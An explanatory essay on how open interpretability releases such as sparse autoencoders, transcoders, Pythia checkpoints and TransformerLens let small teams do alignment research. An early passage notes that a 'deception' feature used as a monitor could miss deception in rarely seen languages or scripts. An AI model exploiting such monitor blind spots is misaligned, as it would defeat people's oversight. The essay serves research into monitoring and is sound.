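# Open research artifacts from large teams as a base for small-team exploration in AI alignment

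## Who builds, who explores, and what is in dispute

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. Some of it needs things that only a well-funded group can make, such as a trained language model or a catalogue of the concepts that a model represents internally. Several groups give these away as open research artifacts, which are research products released for others to work with. The people or groups who make an artifact are its builders. A small team (one person or a handful, without the computing resources to reproduce the artifact) can start its own research from it. The practice is furthest developed in interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out what happens inside a trained model.

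*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a single-author study from Columbia University, shows how one researcher can use what large teams release. It examined Gemma 3 27B, a language model that Google publishes for anyone to download, using Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). This free release breaks the internal states of the Gemma 3 models down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. A website supplied a short label for each feature, such as "Olympic athletes" for feature 4327 at layer 40. Karne gave the model a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has two alphabets, and software can convert text from one to the other without changing a word. The feature fired on the English, the Russian and the Serbian in Latin letters, but not on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic.

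That example came from a set of 300 sentences. At layer 53, the deepest layer with labels, features that should have fired did not on 7.3% of English rewordings and 34.6% of the Serbian Cyrillic versions. Someone using a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model could therefore miss deception in a language that the model rarely saw in training, and nothing in the label would indicate this. Karne paid native speakers $125 to $200 per batch of 200 pairs to check his sentences, while Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the features.

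### Weights, activations and features

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. Training sets the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the training data are public. Some builders also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, so that researchers can look for when an ability first appears.

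While the model processes a sentence, each layer computes numbers called activations, which differ with every input. They are hard to read directly because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. In Karne's study, the dictionary for each layer had 16,384 features, and a typical text used about 22 of them at layer 31. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but imitates what a layer computes, and researchers use it to trace how one feature leads to another.

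An SAE learns its features without labels, so another language model describes each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. These descriptions are guesses and can be poor. Neuronpedia, the website Karne took his labels from, lists three labels for feature 27864 at layer 31 of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B: named entities in many languages, descriptions of network communication, and Slavic patronymics. This is an extreme case, because the site has no recorded activations for that feature, but a visitor who read only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

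A feature may fire whenever a model makes a mistake without helping to cause it. Researchers test for a causal role by changing the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, did this with multiple-choice questions on two smaller Gemma 3 models, again with Google DeepMind's SAEs. They picked out features whose activity predicted wrong answers. Then they took one feature at a time and switched it off, set it to its average or turned it up, and measured how the model's preference shifted between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. Changing features taken from the text of the question or the options shifted the preference more than changing randomly chosen features did. However, the model seldom changed its answer, and the direction of the shift was unstable when the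 researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

### Artifacts and their builders

These examples include most of the kinds of artifact that builders release. Gemma 3 is a model suite, a family of related models that range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (roughly, weights). SAEs and transcoders are trained components fitted to a particular model. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one part of Gemma Scope 2, includes the few lines of code that load an SAE. That code uses a software library, a collection of ready-made routines that users run on their own machines. A hosted service runs on someone else's computers. For instance, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstration lets visitors look through safety-relevant features of Gemma 3 27B in a web browser.

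Company laboratories are the most visible builders, but non-profits, university researchers and individual developers also release artifacts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an SAE for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses it to study grammar. Extracting and encoding the activations for that study took about ten minutes per layer on one graphics processor. Karne, a university researcher, published his sentences and code for others to use, which makes him a builder as well as an explorer. In Mozilla's *Insider Whisper*, a single developer describes training SAEs on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and publishing them with a demonstration that anyone can try.

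TransformerLens is the clearest case of an important artifact that did not come from a large laboratory. It is a library that lets users load an open-weight model on their own machines and read and edit its activations. Nanda wrote it, and the project page lists Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson as its current maintainers. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson introduces himself as a software engineer with ten years in enterprise software, and says that Meyer brought him in. The project still has ties to large laboratories. An older copy of its credits at ecosyste.ms acknowledges a heavy debt to Garcon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own staff, and Nanda is also an author of both Gemma Scope releases. "Small builder" therefore describes who made and maintains the library, but not where all of its ideas came from.

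The explorers are as varied as the builders. One was a trainee on a 14-week mentorship, whose project, *Interpretable Analysis of Features Found in Open-source Sparse Autoencoder (partial replication)*, was meant partly to teach them the method. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026), a more ambitious project, studied whether a model's stated reasoning matches its internal beliefs. Its experiments took a little over 30 hours in total on a single graphics processor on Google Colab.

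### Three possible effects

Small teams clearly use these releases. The dispute is over whether the releases change what small teams study and find. A release could do so by making a question feasible to study, drawing effort away from other questions, or determining the tool everyone uses to study a question. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The builders' own argument is about affordability. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, argue that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs limits research outside industry. A study would support this if it used more of a release than the researchers could have made themselves. Karne's comes close. He compared feature activity across all 62 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, with a trained SAE at every layer, and it is hard to see one person at a university producing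 those from scratch. But many questions need only one SAE on a small model. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) trained its own for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on four of Google's TPU chips, at about three hours a run. Work on that scale is possible without a release, though a release saves some trouble and probably a good deal of trial and error. Better evidence would be a pattern across many teams in which small groups take up a question soon after a release, on the models it covers, with no such change for similar models that lack one.

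Diversion is harder to observe because it concerns work that did not happen. A month spent on Gemma 3's features diverts a team from another project only if the team would otherwise have done that project. Researchers could provide direct evidence by reporting that they dropped a question because no artifact supported it. Indirect evidence would be that work on a neglected topic fell among people who gained access to a new artifact but held steady among comparable people who did not.

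Existing artifacts often divert small teams less than it seems, influencing their choice of model but not necessarily their research question. *A peek inside the black box part 1* uses GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, because pre-trained SAEs existed for it, TransformerLens supported it, and it would run on consumer hardware. However, Anthropic's work on a much larger model inspired the project, so it is far from clear that availability determined the question. A missing artifact also does not always stop people. *From Insight to Action* (2026) uses public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and a newly trained one for Qwen3, for which no public SAE was found.

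Teaching may be a more likely route, since it reaches people before they have settled on a question. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, ARENA, a training programme in technical alignment research, will move its course material to the new suite. In the same post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". So newcomers will learn on a tool that its builders now study less. Whether this diverts them depends on what they would have learned instead and what they go on to do. Many may use the SAEs for the practical work that the builders now favour.

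The effect on the instrument is the easiest to test. If a hundred papers rely on the same sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they share whatever those SAEs miss, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Researchers can check for this by repeating a study with a different SAE and keeping everything else the same. If the result changes, the original finding depended partly on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a design of this sort to compare, on two Gemma models, Google DeepMind's SAEs with a different type trained by members of the research community.

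Karne's two papers give an example of such a check and its limits. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, the earlier paper, Karne (2026) used only Gemma models and a single SAE setting, and warned that other settings might give different patterns. In the later paper, he varied the dictionary size and the number of features active at once, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs. His broader finding, that sentences with the same meaning activate overlapping features across languages and alphabets, held up. He tested his finding about faulty labels more narrowly. It recurs in smaller Gemma models, but he did not test it on another model family or with labels from outside Neuronpedia.

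Neuronpedia had labels for just four of the 62 layers (16, 31, 40 and 53). *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the release (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists the widest choice of SAEs at the same four layers. The layers that Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied are on the corresponding short lists for the smaller models, and one of the two dictionary sizes they used is available only at the layers on those lists. The builders picked four depths per model, presumably for reasons of cost, and that choice largely determined where in the network these later studies looked.

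Software can have the same effect by accident. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that the loading code in SAELens, a shared library, did not automatically apply two settings that a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 needs. Without them, the features came out degenerate and the interventions made no sense. The team noticed and wrote its own loading code, but anyone who missed the problem would have been studying a fault in the loader.

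### Why counting papers is not enough

The number of papers that use an artifact, the obvious measure of its influence, can rise without any change in what researchers study. Suppose 40 papers a year study how models represent grammar, all with home-made SAEs. A laboratory then releases a free suite of SAEs, and the next year another 40 papers study the same question with the suite. The count has risen from zero to 40. The release may still have been valuable, because it saved the teams a lot of money or made their results easier to compare.

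Research questions can also influence what large teams release. McDougall and colleagues write that they trained their suite "in response to a surge of recent work using SAEs". If that work was already growing, it would probably have kept growing for a while without the suite, and some of the later papers would exist anyway. The team also published a list of open problems with the suite, including how SAEs compare with simple baselines on practical tasks. If more papers on that problem appear, the list might be the reason rather than the suite, and a list takes almost no effort to write.

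Counts are more useful when there is something to compare them to. For example, the change in the share of papers on a given question after a release can be compared with the change over the same period for a similar model family that had no release. This comparison is still imperfect because builders don't choose models at random. A laboratory that expects interest in its newest models to grow has good reason to build tools for those models first.

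## What the released models and trained components contain

Which experiments a small team can run on a release depends on details such as which layers it covers and whether its builders published the training data. Whether the team could have built the release itself depends on how much it cost to make.

### Pythia

EleutherAI released Pythia in April 2023 so that researchers could study how language models change during training and as they get larger. The suite has sixteen models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed.

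Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. Training took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or roughly 300 billion tokens per model. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model's weights: one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and one after every 1,000 steps.

Biderman and colleagues used the checkpoints to find when a model starts to do better on questions whose key terms were common in its training text. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, this pattern appeared after 65,000 steps, a little under halfway through training. It was largely absent from the smaller models. The finished models alone would have shown the difference between sizes but not when it arose.

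Because the training data is public and its order is fixed, researchers can also use a script in the release to rebuild each batch and see exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. The team used this to test whether a passage's position in training affects how likely the model is to memorise it. They found no such effect, as memorised passages were spread through training much as independent random events would be.

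Researchers can also resume training from a checkpoint on altered text. The Pythia team made most gendered pronouns feminine for the last 7% or 21% of training, and measured bias fell on the benchmark it chose. This takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, although 7% of a Pythia run is still about 21 billion tokens.

The twin set lets users isolate the effect of repeated text. Removing near-duplicates did not clearly improve performance, contrary to the findings of several earlier papers. The deduplicated collection has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. Users can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the second pass began.

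To keep the Pythia models consistent, the team used one batch size for all of them and an internal layout that other researchers advise against for models below 6 billion parameters. The models still performed about as well as others of their size. The team also kept to English, partly because they did not feel qualified to vet the available multilingual collections, so Pythia is a poor choice for studying how a model handles several languages.

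Pythia is small and old by current standards. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which first appeared in 2024, also come with their training data, code and checkpoints, and go up to 32 billion parameters. They are better suited to questions about more capable models. Pythia is still better for isolating the effect of size, because the OLMo models were not all trained on the same amount of text.

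### How a Gemma Scope autoencoder works

For each token, a Gemma model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer updates these numbers twice. Its attention part first brings in information from earlier tokens, then its MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each token separately. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream at the end of the layer.

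Call the activation at one of these places x, a list of n numbers. The SAE computes a much longer list f, with one entry per feature, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = JumpReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the lists b and c. E gives each feature a score that depends on how well x matches that feature's pattern. Each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, n is 2,304, and the smallest dictionary has 16,384 features.

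JumpReLU decides which features count as active. Every feature has its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.4 becomes 0 and a score of 0.9 stays at 0.9. Early SAEs set only negative scores to 0. To keep the list of active features short, their builders penalised the sum of the scores, but this also lowered the scores of features that belonged on the list. A threshold separates the decision about whether a feature is present from the estimate of how strong it is.

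Training adjusts the SAE to minimise this quantity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in f, and λ is the penalty for each one. Activating a feature lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ, so raising λ gives shorter but less accurate descriptions of the activation. No value of λ suits every purpose, so the team trained several SAEs for each place and dictionary size. Because the count changes only in whole steps, it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training, and the team used an approximation to adjust the thresholds.

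To test an SAE, the team replaced x with x̂ inside the running model and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Of the texts they tried, the SAEs did worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings. They conjecture that this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Karne's faulty labels in Serbian also suggest weaker performance outside English, though they come from the later suite and a different measure. Lieberum and colleagues add that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of SAE quality, so a good result on this test does not show that the SAE's features are the ones the model uses.

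### Transcoders and cross-layer versions

To follow how one feature gives rise to another, researchers have to get through the MLP, where the effect of any one input depends on all the others. A transcoder stands in for the MLP, predicting its output from its input x through a short list of features:

ŷ = Df(x) + c, trained to minimise ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

If a researcher holds the attention pattern fixed, the direct path from a feature in one layer to a feature in a later layer becomes linear. Apart from some rescaling between layers, the earlier feature's contribution to the later one is its strength multiplied by how well its direction matches the input pattern that activates the later one. A researcher can calculate these contributions for every pair of active features and draw them as a graph.

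The replacement is imperfect. In Gemma 2 2B, substituting transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than substituting SAEs of equal sparsity on the MLP output, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that transcoders work less well on modern models and that one of the two implementations has an error. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind added an optional shortcut, a matrix S that carries the input straight to the output:

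ŷ = Df(x) + Sx + c

The shortcut computes the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only need to describe the rest. It improved reconstruction at a given number of active features.

One concept may also be spread over several layers, in which case separate transcoders will each find a piece of it. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read from one layer and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from all layers k up to and including ℓ:

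ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k,ℓ) f(k) + c(ℓ)

This needs a separate matrix D for each pair of layers. A model with 26 layers has 351 pairs, and Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, has 1,953. That is probably why Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. On an example prompt, the cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than ordinary transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the model's output, which makes the graph simpler. The team also trained crosscoders for all five sizes, which apply a similar idea to activations at four chosen layers.

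### What Google DeepMind trained, and what it cost

The first Gemma Scope came out on 31 July 2024. It covers all three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two dictionary sizes each, for a total of 408 SAEs. The whole release has more than 2,000 if different sparsity settings are counted separately. Gemma 2 27B and the chat version of the 9B model have SAEs at only three layers each, and only the 2B model has transcoders. Dictionaries with a million features cover three layers in each of the 2B and 9B models.

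The stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) across both models and all their layers. Lieberum and colleagues kept each number at 32-bit precision, or four bytes, so one token at one layer of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream needs 2,304 × 4 = 9,216 bytes. The smallest SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens, which take up about 37 TB for that one layer. Most of the others trained on 8 billion, which doubles the figure. Gemma 2 9B has wider layers, and the team estimates that 8 billion tokens at a single location in it take up about 100 TiB (110 TB).

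A team that wants to train only one SAE doesn't need to store nearly this much data. The builders kept the activations because they wanted to retrain SAEs repeatedly with different settings, and storing the data for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as generating it again. They advise people who are short of disk space to generate activations during training.

Training a single SAE also takes modest computing time. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, the team could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. But Gemma 2 9B has 126 combinations of layer and place. Training one SAE for each would take the same eight chips about four months, and each extra sparsity setting would add another four. Small teams have enough computing power to train individual SAEs, as the three-hour training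 runs mentioned earlier suggest, but not to cover a whole model.

The stated total was over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. At the launch, Lieberum and colleagues also put it at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. Pythia's sixteen models were each trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, so their parameter counts roughly indicate how much computation their training took relative to GPT-3's. Together they have about 49 billion parameters, or 28% of GPT-3's total. Building a thorough set of SAEs for two medium-sized models thus took nearly as much computation as training the whole Pythia suite.

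Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025. It required storing 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as the first release. Google DeepMind says it trained over a trillion parameters for the suite, up from hundreds of billions. The suite has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, in both base and chat versions. Most layers have dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, each at two levels of sparsity. Four layers per model have a wider choice of dictionaries, with up to a million features.

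The team also changed how it controlled sparsity. Under the original formula, a builder picks the price λ and finds out afterwards how many features are active. The new penalty starts from a target number T:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(2/T)(‖f‖₀ − T)²

The penalty is zero when the number of active features matches the builder's target and grows in both directions, so training settles near the target. With a target of 50, 60 active features add 4λ to the total, and 100 add 100λ. The team added another penalty for features that fire too often, and reports that this removed all features active on more than 10% of tokens. It also used Matryoshka training, which pushes the most important features to the front of the dictionary. Google DeepMind writes that this helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes some flaws of the first suite.

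The chat versions matter for safety work because refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) are easiest to study in models that hold conversations. For the first suite, the team put chat formatting around ordinary documents. For the second, it collected real user prompts from public datasets, had the Gemma models answer them, and continued training the base model's SAEs on the resulting conversations. The older approach was only a modest handicap. In Lieberum and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained for the base model disrupted the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained for the chat model did, though they reconstructed its activations noticeably less well.

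The SAE training text is not public for either suite. A user who notices that no feature responds to a certain dialect therefore can't check whether the training text included that dialect, whereas a Pythia user could check this for a model.

### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes a widely used family of open-weight models, released its own suite of SAEs in April 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes 14 sets of SAEs for seven models with between 1.7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each set covers every layer of its model, for a total of 544 SAEs. The SAEs read only the residual stream, and the suite has no transcoders, so it is less useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

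The SAEs have the same structure as Google DeepMind's but select active features more simply, by keeping the 50 or 100 highest scores for each token and setting the rest to zero. This makes the number of active features predictable, but a comma gets as many as a word with much more meaning, whereas a threshold lets the number vary. The dictionaries are 16 times as long as the activation they describe. For the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, the team also trained dictionaries 64 times as long.

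Alibaba Cloud says the training sample was half a billion tokens, an eighth of the smallest amount used in the first Gemma Scope. This must have made the suite much cheaper to produce, though neither the announcement nor the report's account of the training gives a total cost. It is hard to judge from the builders' own evaluation whether the smaller sample made the features worse, because their report concentrates on uses for the SAEs. It does note that almost all the SAEs ended up with a negligible number of features that never fire.

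Those uses reflect the priorities of a team that develops models. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt and drifted into Chinese. The team ranked the features by how active they were, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it while the model wrote, after which the answer stayed in English. The operation is a small addition to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength, with negative values suppressing the feature. The team then built the same feature into a training objective to teach the model to switch languages less often. A small team could reproduce the first step on one machine, but the training would need more than one.

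Most of the suite describes base models rather than the chat versions that people use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from another group, offers an alternative for three Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It also covers attention and MLP outputs. Its training data comes from FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, whereas Qwen-Scope and both Gemma Scopes rely on private data.

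### Natural language autoencoders

With any SAE, someone still has to work out what each feature means. On 7 May 2026 Anthropic published a method that directly describes activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation.

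The verbalizer starts from a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains one placeholder token. The team rescales the activation h and puts it where the model's internal representation of that token would normally go. The copy then writes a description z in the usual way, one token after another. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into the estimate ĥ. Both copies train to reduce the average of

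‖h − ĥ‖²

over a large number of activations. The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer can't, because choosing words is not a smooth operation, so the team uses reinforcement learning. For the open models, it samples several descriptions of the same activation and trains the verbalizer towards those with the smaller reconstruction error.

Training is unstable when it starts from plain copies of the model, and the verbalizer writes nonsense. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. At that point the reconstruction explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% means always guessing the average and 100% is perfect. Full training raises this to 60–80%.

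A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because nothing in the objective requires the description, z, to be accurate or even readable. The team relies on the summaries and a penalty for drifting from normal text to keep it both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong. For example, when a text is about a dynasty, the description may name one of its kings whom the text never mentions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. A user can catch an invented quotation by checking the input, but can't catch an invented motive that way.

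Researchers can also use the reconstructor to intervene on a model. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the description of its activations mentioned a plan to rhyme on "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The intervention worked about half the time when the added difference was strong enough.

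Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on Claude because its activations are not public. Anthropic instead released its training code and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models. According to a comment in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these are Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The Hugging Face page *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* offers the verbalizer for layer 20 of the Qwen model, and the matching reconstructor is a separate download. The pair explains about 75% of the variance on its training text, which is half chat logs and half web pages from public datasets. Someone interested in layer 10 would have to train another pair.

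Training these components from scratch would take reinforcement learning on two language models at once. Running the verbalizer also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 3 million tokens. The idea itself didn't need a large laboratory, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently reached a closely related method at about the same time. Anthropic's contribution to small teams is mainly the finished training runs.

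### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper about which internal states a model can put into words. According to Anthropic, the lens finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The lens requires no trained network.

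A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case it records how much each number in the model's final activation would change if someone nudged each number in an earlier one. The table for a single prompt depends on the details of that prompt. Averaging over many prompts, and over pairs of positions in which the second is the same as or later than the first, keeps the part of the relationship that holds generally:

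J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ for the token at position t. To read an activation h from that layer, a researcher multiplies it by J(ℓ) and then treats the result as if it were the model's final activation:

scores = U · norm(J(ℓ) h)

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation makes the model more likely to say. The lens is an approximation because derivatives describe small changes. It also has no entry for a concept that the model can't name in one token, though an SAE might represent such a concept as a single feature.

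For a model with activations 2,304 numbers wide, J(ℓ) has about 5 million entries per layer, a fourteenth the size of the smallest Gemma Scope SAE. The straightforward way to compute it takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the final activation, or about 2.3 million passes for 1,000 prompts. One machine can do this without storing activations or searching for good settings.

*JLence*, one developer's GitHub project, reproduces the method on an Apple M3 Max laptop chip with 64 GB of memory, using Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters. According to its documentation, no public code was available, so the developer wrote a few hundred lines from the published description. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

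Gemma Scope and the Jacobian lens might steer research differently. A team that wants ready-made SAEs has to use a model that someone has covered, often at a layer the builders favoured, while a team that wants a Jacobian lens can use almost any open-weight model that fits on its machine. If small teams choose models because others have already done the computation, SAE studies should cluster on the covered models more than lens studies do. Such a difference would not be conclusive, because the lens is new and early users tend to try whatever models they already have.

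The table below lists the resource requirements. The memory figures are estimates for the weights of the smallest and largest models at two bytes per parameter, and running the models takes somewhat more. The smallest SAEs add less than a gigabyte, but an SAE with a million features for Gemma 3 27B adds about 11 billion parameters.

| Artifact | Builder | Date | Models covered | Cost to make | Hardware needed to use it |
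|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | April 2023 | 16 models of its own, 70M to 12B | Roughly 28% of GPT-3's training computation (estimate) | 0.1 to 24 GB; about 3.7 TB of disk for all checkpoints of one 12B model |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B in full, 27B in part | Over 20% of GPT-3's training computation; about 20 PiB stored | 5 to 54 GB, plus the SAEs |
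| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | About 110 PB stored; over 1 trillion parameters trained | 0.5 to 54 GB, plus the SAEs |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba's Qwen team | April 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | No total given; 0.5 billion training tokens | 3 to 70 GB, plus the SAEs |
| Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | May 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | No total given; reinforcement learning on two copies of each model | 15 to 140 GB for the verbalizer, and as much again for the model it describes |
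| Jacobian lens | Anthropic | July 2026 | Any open-weight model, once the user has computed the matrix | One averaging run per model | A laptop with 64 GB sufficed for models up to 9B |

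## How shared software and hosted access work

The software that ordinarily runs an open-weight model discards most of the activations. Shared libraries provide the extra code researchers need to read or change them. Large models also need more memory than most research groups have. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. Hosted services let people work on bigger models from a laptop.

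### TransformerLens and its common format

A hook is a function attached to a point in a model that runs whenever the computation reaches that point. It receives the activation there and can save or change it. TransformerLens puts hook points throughout a model and gives them the same names in every model. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer. A researcher can therefore run an experiment written for GPT-2 on a Llama model by changing little more than the model's name and the layer numbers.

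Until 2026, the library's developers did this by rewriting each model family to fit a single transformer program of their own. Companies differ over details such as where to normalise activations, so the developers had to reproduce each choice, convert the published weights to their own layout and check that the outputs matched the original. Nobody could study an architecture with TransformerLens until someone had done this work, and any small difference from the original could also cause bugs. Larson calls this the biggest pain point of the first two versions, and writes that requests for particular models kept accumulating.

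Conversion also slowed loading. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, while three other libraries took between 4.5 and 6 seconds.

Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs the model code from Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library unchanged and adds hook points on top. Each architecture still needs an adapter. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, an adapter defines the model's settings, a map from its internal names to the common ones, and any reshaping of its weights. Writing an adapter is much less work than reimplementing the model. Version 2.0 covered about two dozen model families, while 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and around 9,000 models. A researcher with a completely new architecture must still write an adapter or wait for one, though Larson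 is building a tool that has Claude write the first draft.

The new version can also catch out people who bring old code to it. The old loader changed the weights to make them easier to analyse. GPT-2, for instance, multiplies a normalised activation n by learned numbers γ and adds β before applying the next matrix W and adding b. The loader merged these steps:

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W · diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b)

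Both sides are equal, so the model's predictions stay the same. But code that reads the activation just before the matrix gets n in one case and γ ⊙ n + β in the other. The new loader keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode, so an old notebook that doesn't turn it on may run without an error but produce different numbers from before. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. It also lists options missing from the new loader, including the one that split a model across several graphics cards.

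### How NNsight records an experiment

NNsight is a library from Northeastern University that works on any network built in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for writing neural networks. Users refer to the parts of a model by the names its makers gave them, so a new architecture needs no adapter, but users may have to change the names in their code when they switch models. NNsight can run an experiment on the user's own machine or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded for researchers.

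Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it with three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron here is one of the numbers that the layer's MLP computes halfway through, before a final matrix turns them back into an activation of the usual size. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the experiment sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token. This makes the model reverse its meaning, for example by producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth". If `mlp16` stands for that final matrix, the experiment takes three lines:

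```
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp16.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

When Python reaches the two indented lines, NNsight records their operations instead of carrying them out. At this point the user's machine has only an outline of the model, which lists the layers and their shapes but contains no weights. Each reference to part of the model returns a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder adds a step to the record. The second line becomes an instruction to fetch the input of that matrix, overwrite three numbers and put the result back. The third becomes an instruction to keep the model's output. By the end of the block, the record describes the complete experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this record an intervention graph.

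They define it by treating the model's computation as a network C of values V and operations A. The researcher's code forms another network C′, with its own values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of links connect them:

getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter takes a value from the model into the researcher's code, and a setter puts a result back into the model. In the example, one getter fetches the neurons, one setter returns them with their new values, and another getter fetches the output. The combined network must not contain a loop, so a researcher can't use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 16 during the same run, because the model doesn't compute layer 20 until it has finished layer 16.

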